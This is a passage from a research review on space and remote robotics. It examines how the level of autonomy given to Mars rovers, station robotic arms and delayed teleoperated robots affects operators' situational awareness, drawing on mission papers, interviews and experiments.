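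None of the missions described here provides all three. The teams driving rovers on Mars often lowered the rovers' autonomy, but mainly to save time and energy. The ground controllers of the station's arms adapted their methods to poor awareness, but they gave up direct control instead of taking more.

### Human-planned drives on Mars

In the 1970s, Soviet drivers on Earth watched video from the Lunokhod rovers and steered them across more than 40 kilometres of the Moon. Mars is too far away for such direct control, as Maimone noted in *Planetary Rover Systems* (2009).

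NASA's first Mars rover, Sojourner, could do some of its own driving when it landed in 1997. Its team made little use of this ability, partly out of caution, according to *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007). The paper is mainly about the next two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. Drivers typically sent each rover one set of commands per Martian day and could choose how much of the driving it worked out for itself.

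In a directed drive, people studied pictures of the ground, chose a path and specified every movement. The rover stopped if it tilted too far or a motor stalled, but it did not look ahead. In autonomous navigation, it photographed the ground with pairs of cameras, mapped the obstacles, scored dozens of possible paths and took the best one. The rover could also use visual odometry, comparing successive pictures to measure how far it had really moved and detect when its wheels were slipping.

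| Way of driving | Who looks for obstacles | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | People, beforehand | up to 124 metres per hour |
| Autonomous navigation | Rover | 10 to 36 metres per hour |
| Visual odometry | People, beforehand | up to 10 metres per hour |
| Autonomous navigation with visual odometry | Rover | about 6 metres per hour |

The differences come from the rover's slow computer, which often needed two to three minutes to process one pair of pictures. Energy and temperature limits typically allowed only one and a half to two hours of driving a day. On level ground, drivers therefore planned a directed drive for as far as they could see a safe path, then let the rover navigate for the rest of the time. The rover might cover 50 metres in the first 25 minutes and another 20 metres in the next hour. With autonomous navigation alone, the same 70 metres would have taken two to seven hours.

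The drivers regularly used less autonomy than the rover had, to save time. By contrast, a robot that stops to ask a question over a slow link loses time. Directed drives were faster for the rover because people did the slow part, analyzing the terrain, before the drive began. The advantage also depended on the speed of the rover's computer. Biesiadecki and colleagues expected later rovers to have faster processors, which would weaken this reason for directed driving, regardless of how it affected the drivers' awareness.

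Planning a directed drive took attention. In the first months, drivers often needed up to 10 hours to plan 20 to 40 metres, though later they often needed only two to four hours for more than 100 metres. They measured rocks in the pictures and simulated the drive on a three-dimensional model of the ground. They probably knew that ground better than if they had only given the rover a destination, but Biesiadecki and colleagues don't report measuring what the drivers knew.

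Even a measurement would have been hard to interpret, because drivers could plan a directed drive only where they already had good pictures. On the plains where Spirit landed, they could not reliably see hazards more than about 70 metres away, and a slight rise 50 metres off could hide several metres of ground behind it. On Martian day 109 of its mission, they sent Spirit over a nearby horizon into terrain nobody had seen. Autonomous navigation was the only way to go further that day, and it steered the rover around large rocks.

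The drivers could thus lower the rover's autonomy when they had good information, but had to raise it when they didn't. They would therefore be better informed on directed drives than on more autonomous ones, even if planning had taught them nothing.

### Slipping wheels

Drivers could not always predict wheel slip, even after studying the pictures carefully. As Spirit climbed towards a high point called Larry's Lookout, its wheels slipped so badly on a 16-degree slope that it made no progress. A few metres further on, it lost only 20% of its movement on a steeper slope of 19 degrees. Biesiadecki and colleagues could see no difference between the two surfaces. Even a driver who had noticed and understood everything in the pictures would have failed to foresee the slip, so giving that driver more of the decisions would not have helped.

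However, drivers learned from experience. On day 339, Spirit drove through a loose mixture of sand and rocks, and a potato-sized rock jammed in one of its wheels. The team spent a week moving the rover cautiously to get the rock out. More than 100 Martian days later, the rover reached similar ground. The drivers recognised the danger and told Spirit to check for slip and stop if it bogged down. It stopped on day 454 after measuring more than 90% slip. Later pictures showed rocks about to fall into the wheels, so the team retreated and found another way to the summit.

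The rover's software could detect rocks and steps by their shape but could not recognise treacherous sand by its appearance. People learned to do so from a single example, which Biesiadecki and colleagues consider a key strength of human terrain analysis. Changing the software to handle a new kind of ground took months to a year. This difference is the strongest sign in the rover record that human involvement improved awareness.

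But the rover's level of autonomy before the fault may have had little to do with what the drivers learned. They would probably have learned the same lesson from a week with a jammed wheel even if the rover had been navigating by itself when the rock got in.

The stop on day 454 resembles safe mode on a small scale. In safe mode, a spacecraft that detects a serious fault stops its programme and waits for people on Earth to diagnose it. This does reduce the spacecraft's autonomy, mainly to protect it, but it can also give people time to catch up. Spirit's team learned about the loose rocks from the new pictures, but if the rover had sent the same pictures and kept driving, it might have jammed its wheels before anyone looked at them.

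Opportunity had a worse incident on day 446. It had crossed many sand ripples without trouble, but this time its wheels sank more than halfway into the sand, and the team spent weeks dealing with it. Fong and colleagues, probably describing the same incident, attribute it to overconfidence in autonomous driving after the properties of the ground had subtly changed.

According to Fong and colleagues, the team responded by having the rover use visual odometry to recognise high slip by itself. The team could instead have taken back more of the driving to watch the ground more closely, since overconfidence in a machine is a common reason for operators falling out of the loop. Visual odometry made the rover better at monitoring but did little for the drivers' vigilance. It was still a sensible choice, because a rover that is digging itself in can stop within a few steps, while its drivers may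 not find out until the day's data arrive.

### Planning during the Martian night

People could spend hours planning a drive because the rovers were inactive at night. According to Fong and colleagues, data arrived in the Martian afternoon, and the team had about 18 hours to prepare commands for the next morning. Even a 44-minute round trip for a signal is short by comparison. In the waiting calculation, the night is the period *w*, when the robot doesn't need an answer.

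A designer could use such a pause for questions meant to maintain the operator's awareness. A robot that sends its question at the end of a working day and gets a reply by morning loses no working time, even at Mars. A robot that looks after an empty station could do the same before it recharges, as long as the question is not urgent, as it would be if a vent were blocked and carbon dioxide were rising.

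The routine required a large staff. A day's plan typically contained 500 to 1,000 commands. More than 300 people worked on ground control during the first 90 days, and several dozen were still doing so years later. One group checked the rover's health while another reviewed the scientific results, and then the two groups negotiated a plan. An operator who supervises a robot alone and also has a cargo schedule to manage could not stay this involved, so the rover teams' success with human planning is weak evidence that one person could do the same.

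The work schedule also affected what the planners knew. A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the staff at first started work 40 minutes later every day. They could not keep this up, and after three months they moved to a schedule closer to normal working days. Under the new schedule, they had to plan before the previous day's results had arrived on several days each month. They were then working from older information, even though the rovers were no more autonomous than before. Fong and colleagues say the new schedule gave up some scientific return for a routine that the team could sustain indefinitely.

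### Controlling the station's arms from the ground

Astronauts aboard the space station steer its large robotic arm with two hand controllers. Ground controllers first operated the arm in 2005 to free the crew for other work. The station's crew had shrunk to two while the Space Shuttle was grounded after the loss of *Columbia*, so crew time was especially scarce.

Fong and colleagues report that ground controllers typically have much lower awareness than the crew because they lack good, continuous views of the work site and their data arrive late. They therefore send separate commands instead of steering continuously. They issue each command in two stages, one to arm it and one to carry it out, and two controllers must verify it before it goes to the station. When ground control of the large arm began, the team also tested the planned movements in simulators and surveyed the area by video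 to confirm that it matched the simulators' models.

Here, unlike on Mars, the people involved cited poor awareness as a reason for how they worked, but they did not respond by lowering the robot's autonomy. Ground controllers gave up steering the large arm and relied on automatic movements. They use both manual and supervised control for Dextre, a two-armed maintenance robot that works at the end of the large arm, but still send one command at a time. The precautions limit the damage a poorly informed controller can do, but only the video survey clearly gives the controller more information.

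The double checks are a little like confirmation questions, since someone must approve an action before it happens. But controllers can check a command against a written procedure without thinking much about where the arm is, so the checks may catch wrong commands without changing controllers' awareness. Fong and colleagues report no measurements that would show whether this happens.

Routine work can succeed under these conditions. In August 2010, ground controllers used Dextre to remove and replace a station component for the first time. However, controllers need approval for their detailed procedures before each activity, which leaves little flexibility if something goes wrong. If a robot reports an unexpected obstruction, for example, they have no written procedure for it. Fong and colleagues conclude that ground control still needs better methods for handling unexpected events.

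### Five professionals from the space industry

Mission papers describe what a team did but may leave out the less technical reasons for it. In *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams asked five space robotics professionals how they choose a robot's level of autonomy. All three researchers belong to the group that developed performative autonomy. *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (2024) reports their preliminary results from the same interviews, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

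The participants came from five companies, from startups to large firms, and had about 5 to 25 years of experience. Most had started as engineers and now managed projects or companies. Only one had worked as a spacecraft operator, so the participants can explain how companies choose a level of autonomy better than they can describe what happens to an operator's attention during a long shift. Smith and colleagues recommend speaking to more operators.

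The interviews were held online in November 2023 and lasted 30 minutes to an hour each. One researcher read all the transcripts, marked recurring ideas with 30 labels, and sorted these into three main themes with 17 sub-themes. The paper does not mention anyone else labelling the transcripts independently, so the themes partly reflect one reader's judgement.

Participants gave several reasons for keeping autonomy low. Computers that can survive in space are often too weak for complex decisions. A new kind of robot has no track record in space, so one participant planned to rely heavily on human control at first and use data from early missions to develop the automation. A capability that only one mission will use may not be worth its price. When a failure would be very costly, a person on the ground can check a satellite's sensor readings against other information.

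Long delays were a reason to use more autonomy. One participant described a mission with a lag of an hour or more and operations that lasted only a few minutes, so an operation would be over by the time a question reached Earth. Participants also saw no alternative to autonomy for large fleets, or for decisions that depend on more data than the link can carry.

Two decisions had more to do with people's feelings. To increase trust, one company let people abort its system's operations, although an abort at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. In another case, a participant gave astronauts a role the system didn't need so that they "felt involved in the mission".

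The second decision is the closest thing in the interviews to performative autonomy, because the system could have managed alone but the designers gave people something to do for the astronauts' own benefit. Taking part may also have kept the astronauts informed, but the participant described the benefit as a feeling of involvement, which people can have while misunderstanding what the machine is doing.

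Participants disagreed most clearly about money and trust.

| Issue | One view | Another view |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of autonomy | It typically costs more than it saves | It costs more at first but saves money later |
| Cost of people | They are the cheapest computers available | Trained staff are expensive, especially for a rare task |
| Trust in autonomy | Space professionals distrust it and want to be able to take control | Many of them have a false sense of security |

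The first two disagreements partly reflect different kinds of missions. Developing autonomy may pay for itself if a company can reuse it on every satellite it services, but it may not for a single expensive probe. The third disagreement is harder to settle, and each view may be right about different people.

Participants also had mixed opinions of human judgement. One said people would always have a role because they sometimes understand a situation more completely than a computer, but also worried about operators seizing the controls and burning all the propellant. These views are compatible if people are good at deciding what to do but bad at steering under pressure. In that case, it would be better to ask a distant operator to choose between repairs than to give them a joystick.

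The same participant named two useful considerations before involving a person: who will have more information at that moment, and whether the person's intervention could leave the system unable to continue. If a vent is blocked, for example, the robot has the newest pictures, but the operator may know more about the station's other equipment and when the next crew arrives. It would then be more useful to ask the operator about priorities than about where to place the robot's arm.

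None of the answers that Smith and colleagues quote gives operator awareness as a reason for lowering autonomy. The participants may still have considered it important, since the paper lists five of the main interview questions and none mentions it. In their own recommendations, the researchers warn that supervisors tend to be less aware than people who operate a system manually, and suggest that delegating some control to supervisors may help. They base this on earlier research, including the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, rather than on what the five participants had seen.

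### When lower autonomy requires more awareness

The company that added an abort button also created a new need for awareness, because people have to know when it is safe to press. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) examine this problem more generally in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*. They distinguish the awareness a person has from the awareness the job requires at that moment, and argue that the gap between them matters more than a high awareness score.

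Researchers interviewed 16 people in Australia for an hour and a half each, none of whom worked with robots in space. Their robots searched simulated disaster sites, picked apples, surveyed mines, made aircraft parts and held a camera in surgical training, among other things. Seven of the 16 said lower autonomy generally increased what they needed to know. Someone supervising a rover that drives itself may only need to know whether it is stuck, but someone steering it has to know about the rocks in its path.

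Taking back control from a robot can leave an operator better informed but less able to do the job, if lower autonomy raises the operator's awareness a little but raises the awareness the job requires a lot. Researchers who measured only the operator's awareness would count this as a success. Having the robot ask questions has an advantage here, because asking which of three repairs to try adds only one decision to what the operator has to understand.

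Four participants described what can happen when people take over without enough awareness. In a search-and-rescue exercise, a robot was moving slowly on a rocky slope. Its operators could not judge the terrain well from their display, so they took control and forced the robot upwards. It rolled over and broke the drone on its back. In a factory, a robot was standing still while it planned, and someone who thought it had broken down interfered with its work.

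These people lowered a robot's autonomy when they understood it least. Taking over may have taught them something about the slope, but only after the damage was done. A slow link would make this mistake more likely, because an operator would see the robot starting to tip only after it had fallen. An operator who has lost track of what the robot is doing should look at recent pictures before taking control, and the robot should stay still in the meantime if it safely can.

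Robots that change their own autonomy can place more demands on operators. Two participants had worked with a robot that could switch between driving itself and letting them steer. They had to notice each switch and judge whether it was right, and one described switching back and forth in a fight for control. On a link with a 14-second round trip, each exchange would take at least 14 seconds, and the operator could easily respond to a mode the robot had already left.

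Half of the participants said that slow or unreliable communication reduced their awareness. Their examples include both lagging video and complete loss of contact, so the interviews do not isolate the effect of delay. Senaratne and colleagues also define a measure that suits slow links well: the time between a robot needing help and a person realising it. Even if the person watches the screen constantly, this time cannot be shorter than the one-way delay.

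### Slower robots and fewer reasons to watch

Ten of the 16 participants maintained awareness by regularly scanning their displays or watching the robot. Some reminded themselves not to neglect any robot for more than a few minutes. This worked without any change in autonomy, but it took training and added to their mental load. An operator with a cargo schedule could do something similar with a timer.

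Six operators made the job easier by slowing or stopping robots or doing tasks one at a time. An artist who worked with a large robot ran it at a quarter of its normal speed after realising they did not know enough about what was going on. Senaratne and colleagues point out that such methods reduce the awareness a person needs but make the work take longer.

Slowing the robot is a useful alternative on a lunar link, and the robot can keep all of its autonomy. At a quarter of its speed, a robot that would travel 1.4 metres during a 14-second round trip covers only 35 centimetres, so the operator's picture of its position is less out of date. At Mars the effect is too small to help with steering, since even the slower robot could travel 66 metres during a 44-minute round trip.

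The future systems participants wanted do not fit the proposed remedy very well. Eleven wanted systems that could predict when a robot would need human help and alert them. Some imagined robots that asked for advice on unfamiliar ground and did other work until they got an answer. The robot would need answers to these questions, as in collaborative control. Participants liked the idea because they would no longer have to watch constantly. A robot that reliably asks for help may therefore leave its operator less aware between questions, which is reasonable as long as the robot can tell when it is in trouble.

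Seven operators suggested that a system could adapt when its operator was tired, stressed or inattentive. Several wanted the robot to take over more of the work, as in most adaptive automation. Two suggested stopping the robot if the operator was not paying attention and time allowed. One noted that an operator may be overloaded because the robot has gone wrong, in which case giving it more responsibility would be a mistake.

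The agreement among the participants is weaker evidence than it looks. Fourteen of them worked in robotics research or engineering. The interviewer also explained the theory of awareness before asking for problems caused by gaps in awareness, so it is not surprising that everyone could describe some. The examples are useful for showing how things can go wrong, but they do not establish how often lower autonomy helps or hurts.

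### Comparisons that a mission team could make

Interviews are also limited because people cannot describe events they never noticed. Someone who overlooked a failing battery may remember an uneventful shift. Mission records are incomplete too, since they preserve commands and faults but rarely what each person believed at the time. An uneventful mission may mean that its operators were well informed, or that they never faced a difficult situation.

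A Mars rover team could fill part of this gap without using any of the rover's time. Just before the day's data arrived, planners would write down whether they expected the rover to have reached its goal, how much its wheels had slipped and what hazards lay nearby, then compare their answers with the data. Where a directed drive and autonomous navigation were both safe, the team could choose between them at random, so that neither had the advantage of easier terrain.

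Planners who had specified a rover's every movement would be better at predicting its position, so fairer questions would be about things they had not decided, such as the rover's energy reserves or the ground beside its path.

The same method could test whether awareness recovers. Planners return from days off with outdated knowledge of the rover, like the operator who switches from a cargo schedule to a blocked vent, but they have more time to catch up. Half of them, chosen at random, could start by planning a directed drive, while the others spent the same amount of time reviewing the same images and left the navigation to the rover. If the first group then answered more questions correctly, the gain would have come from making the decisions and not just from seeing the images.

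## Delayed control of robots on Earth

People who send robots into dangerous places on Earth usually steer them in real time, whereas Mars rover planners have a whole night to prepare each drive. According to Chiou and colleagues, operators still directly control most robots for bomb disposal, search and rescue and nuclear decommissioning because autonomous methods are not robust enough, and the interfaces they use have hardly changed in 30 years. Experiments with such robots suggest what a distant operator would face after taking back control over a slow link.

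Most of this evidence comes from studies with short delays. *Towards Massive Interaction with Generalist Robotics* (2024), a review of remote robot control through virtual and augmented reality, found that 49% of studies did not consider latency and 23% mentioned it without measuring it. Most reported delays were under half a second.

### Steering takes attention

Even a short delay makes remote driving harder. North Carolina State University describes an experiment in which 22 people drove a remote-controlled car around a course with lags of 0.4 to 1 second. With longer lags, they took longer and made more errors. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) compared six delay conditions and found that as the delay grew, people drove a mobile robot more slowly but still steered it less accurately.

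People also take longer to find things when control is delayed. In *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017), the average time to discover an exploration target was 150% longer with a delay of 2.6 seconds than with 0.3 seconds. Noticing a target is part of level 1 awareness, so this result is more relevant to operator awareness than lap times are. But some of the extra time may come from drivers moving more cautiously and reaching the targets later, and the result applies only to similar rover speeds and video quality.

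Someone steering a robot over a delay has to remember the commands still on their way and work out where the robot will be when the next one arrives. A driver who gets this wrong overshoots and then has to correct. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes the same problem with robot arms, where accumulated delays lead operators to misjudge the robot's state and make unnecessary corrections, especially in fine tasks.

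*Managing workload in human–robot interaction* (Prewett, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) uses a theory by Wickens that suggests why this could reduce awareness. In the theory, perceiving and thinking share mental resources, such as working memory, while responding uses separate ones. Moving a joystick should therefore reduce awareness only a little, but predicting the position of a delayed robot should reduce it much more, because prediction uses working memory that the operator also needs to understand the rest of the situation. For example, an operator who is trying to keep a robot's arm clear of a cable may not notice that carbon dioxide is rising.

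Few experiments on delay have measured operator awareness. Prewett and colleagues reviewed eight experiments that varied latency. Six measured errors and efficiency, one usability and one reaction time, but the review lists none that measured awareness. *Comparative analysis of model-based predictive shared control for delayed operation* assumes that delay makes people less aware of their task, and proposes that the person and the robot share control.

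### Robots that guard against collisions

*An investigation of real world control of robotic assets under communication latency* (Luck, McDermott and colleagues, 2006) reports one of the eight experiments. People drove an unmanned ground vehicle while the researchers varied the length of the delay, whether it stayed constant, and how autonomous the vehicle was. In guarded teleoperation, the person steers while the vehicle protects itself from obstacles. People made more errors as the delay grew, but fewer with guarded than with ordinary teleoperation. Guarded teleoperation did little to increase their speed. A varying delay was worse than a constant one, because people could not adjust to it as well.

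A University of Michigan project led by Dawn Tilbury studied how semi-autonomous control interacts with delay. The Automotive Research Center's *Teleoperation with Semi-Autonomous Behaviors and Latency* lists an experiment in which 20 people drove a small simulated robot around obstacles for two minutes at a time, looking for boxes marked with letters. The round-trip delay was 0.4 or 0.8 seconds. In one mode, the robot carried out every command, even if that meant hitting something. In the other, its software followed the person's commands as closely as it could while avoiding obstacles.

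Tilbury's team measured collisions, boxes found and how much of the area people had seen, but not awareness. The software reduced collisions at both delays. It had little effect on the area seen at the shorter delay and a much larger effect at the longer one. The number of boxes found showed a similar trend. The robot could not recognise the boxes, so people may have found more because they could pay less attention to steering, or simply because the robot covered more ground.

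More autonomy did not always help. In a second experiment with 20 people, drivers in some trials steered a waypoint, a marker ahead of the robot, while the robot drove towards it. With the waypoint, they covered 6.5% less area than with guarded steering, about the same loss as from doubling the delay, and had more collisions. Many found the waypoint hard to control with a joystick.

The team also tried running the collision software at the operator's end. The projected path on the screen responded immediately, but the software had to estimate where the robot and the obstacles were. People covered less ground and collided more often than when the software ran on the robot. A proxy at the operator's end can help with planning, but software that prevents collisions needs current sensor readings. A space robot should therefore keep its own collision protection even after an operator takes over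 steering.

In *Model Following Control Strategies and Human Interface Techniques*, 18 people steered a simulated underwater vehicle through an obstacle course with a signal delay. They were faster and more accurate with a display aid that used a model in the vehicle's controller, whereas an ordinary predictive display keeps its model at the control station. Because people kept control of the vehicle's movements, the experiment is evidence about better steering tools rather than about a change in autonomy.

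### Driving a virtual rover

Luz, Silva and Ventura (2023), in *Enhanced Teleoperation Interfaces for Multi-Second Latency Conditions*, tested a delay of 1.5 seconds each way, close to the shortest possible between Earth and the Moon. Thirty people drove a simulated rover, whose wheels often slipped, and had 13 minutes to find and photograph five numbered boxes.

Everyone drove the rover with three interfaces. The first showed only the delayed picture and a map. The second added a prediction of the rover's path and position. With the third, people drove an avatar, a transparent image of the rover that responded at once, and the real rover found its own way to the avatar's position. If the avatar passed through a wall, the rover looked for a route around it.

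| Interface | Average time | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct steering | 577 seconds | 8.6 |
| Direct steering with prediction | 526 seconds | 11.1 |
| Avatar | 560 seconds | 3.7 |

The differences in time were not significant, but the avatar clearly reduced collisions compared with both forms of direct steering. It also lowered workload by about 12 points out of 100 and mental demand by about 14 compared with direct steering without a prediction. This is the best evidence in these experiments that direct control over a delay uses up attention. An operator who took the steering back from the avatar would have more to think about and would probably hit more obstacles.

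The prediction did not reduce collisions, and the rover travelled 29% further with it. Luz and colleagues think operators trusted the prediction and drove more continuously, but the prediction did not account for wheel slip. By the time operators saw a slip, it was often too late to correct the course. Matheson and colleagues had found that predictive displays helped, but Luz and colleagues note that earlier work mostly tested such displays in ideal environments, without wheel slip or uneven ground.

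The avatar and the Michigan waypoint were both markers that people steered and a robot followed, but differences in how they were tested may explain why their results seem to conflict. Luz and colleagues used a delay nearly four times as long as the longer one in Michigan. They also compared the avatar with steering that had no collision protection, whereas the Michigan study compared the waypoint with steering that had it. Much of the avatar's advantage may therefore have come from the rover's ability to avoid obstacles, and guarded steering might have provided some of the same benefit.

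Luz and colleagues did not measure awareness. Their eye tracking showed only that participants looked at the camera picture more than at the map. Several participants said they sometimes forgot about the delay when using the avatar, and became frustrated when the rover did not move at once. They knew where they wanted the rover to be, but may have had a poorer idea of where it was. The lower workload could have come partly from paying less attention to the real rover. An awareness probe about the rover's position, rather than the avatar's, would have tested this.

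### Why drivers took back the steering

In a fourth condition, people could switch between the avatar and direct steering with the prediction. They steered directly 55% of the time and switched about 0.8 times a minute. They mostly switched to direct steering to make fine adjustments or to get past small obstacles that the rover's sensors had missed. They mostly returned to the avatar to reach distant places or to cope with slipping wheels.

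Drivers took over when the rover could not detect an obstacle, because they had better information. When its wheels slipped, they could see the slip only after a delay, so they often gave the rover more autonomy to deal with it. The four most common reasons for changing the level of autonomy did not include wanting to find out what the rover was doing.

People who switched more often were no faster and had no fewer collisions. The experiment cannot show whether the option to switch helped overall, because everyone did the switching condition last, on a larger course.

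Switching over a slow link also creates a period when the controls and the robot are in different modes. The avatar or prediction appeared as soon as the driver requested a change, but the rover stayed in its previous mode for at least three seconds. Luz and colleagues displayed an arrow until the change took effect to limit confusion. At 0.8 switches a minute, these periods took up about 2.4 seconds of every minute. With a 14-second round trip, they would take up about 11 seconds.

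On a longer mission, operators might take over less often. Luz and colleagues cite a study of a NASA reconnaissance exercise in which people intervened when problems interrupted an autonomous robot. The interventions occurred every 24 minutes on average and lasted an average of 5.6 minutes, ranging from 1.6 to 17.9 minutes. An operator who worked on a cargo schedule between interventions would have to work out what had happened each time. This might take up some of the 5.6 minutes, but the average does not separate time spent understanding the problem from time spent fixing it.

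### Doorways and failing links

In search and rescue, a robot may have to get through a doorway when its steering is unreliable. *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) tested software that combined the driver's commands with the robot's own. In informal tests with a delay but without the software, the robot was almost impossible to steer accurately. With the software, people got the robot through the doorway despite the delay, but took longer than they did without a delay.

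*VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) also found that shared control improved navigation when commands arrived late. Drivers only had to indicate the general direction. For future research, however, the paper proposes giving the driver's commands more weight in narrow corridors or when the robot is stuck. The doorway test is a reason to be careful with this proposal. A driver may judge a narrow gap better than the robot, but that helps little if each correction arrives too late. The driver's judgement would be more useful for choosing which gap to try.

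Some designers give the robot more autonomy when the link deteriorates. *Comparison of Semi-autonomous Mobile Robot Control Strategies* (2022) proposes that a robot take over briefly when unstable communication compromises the steering. The robot's software steers it away from obstacles as if they repelled it. This protects the robot while the operator is least aware of its situation, but when the link recovers, the operator may find the robot somewhere unexpected and have to work out what happened before resuming control.

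### Steering or single decisions

There is also a theoretical reason to hand decisions, rather than steering, back to the operator. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) weighs the expected quality of a person's decision against the harm caused by waiting for it. As in Crandall and Goodrich's account of neglect, a robot that needs only general guidance loses less by waiting than one that depends on a person for every movement. But that guidance may help less because it is less detailed.

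Over a lunar link with a 14-second delay, one quick choice takes 24 seconds, while 20 separate movements involve nearly five minutes of waiting. The operator also doesn't have to keep predicting the robot's position while choosing.

The safety and workload data favour leaving the movements to the robot, but they only indirectly support asking the operator for single decisions. Drivers still moved the avatar continuously, and none of these experiments compared steering with occasionally choosing among options. The experiments also did not probe awareness, so they cannot show whether people used the freed attention to understand the situation better or just found the work easier.

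Steering also lets people act on things the robot has missed. Luz and colleagues cite earlier research by Fong and colleagues in which scouting missions were more successful when operators could control a rover manually than when it navigated autonomously. A robot that cannot detect a small obstacle will not ask about it, so an operator who can only answer questions may be unable to warn it. Designers could let the operator mark the obstacle on the robot's map and leave the driving to the robot. Over a slow link, the robot would need to stop or slow down whenever it entered ground the operator had not yet seen, so that a warning could arrive before it reached an obstacle.
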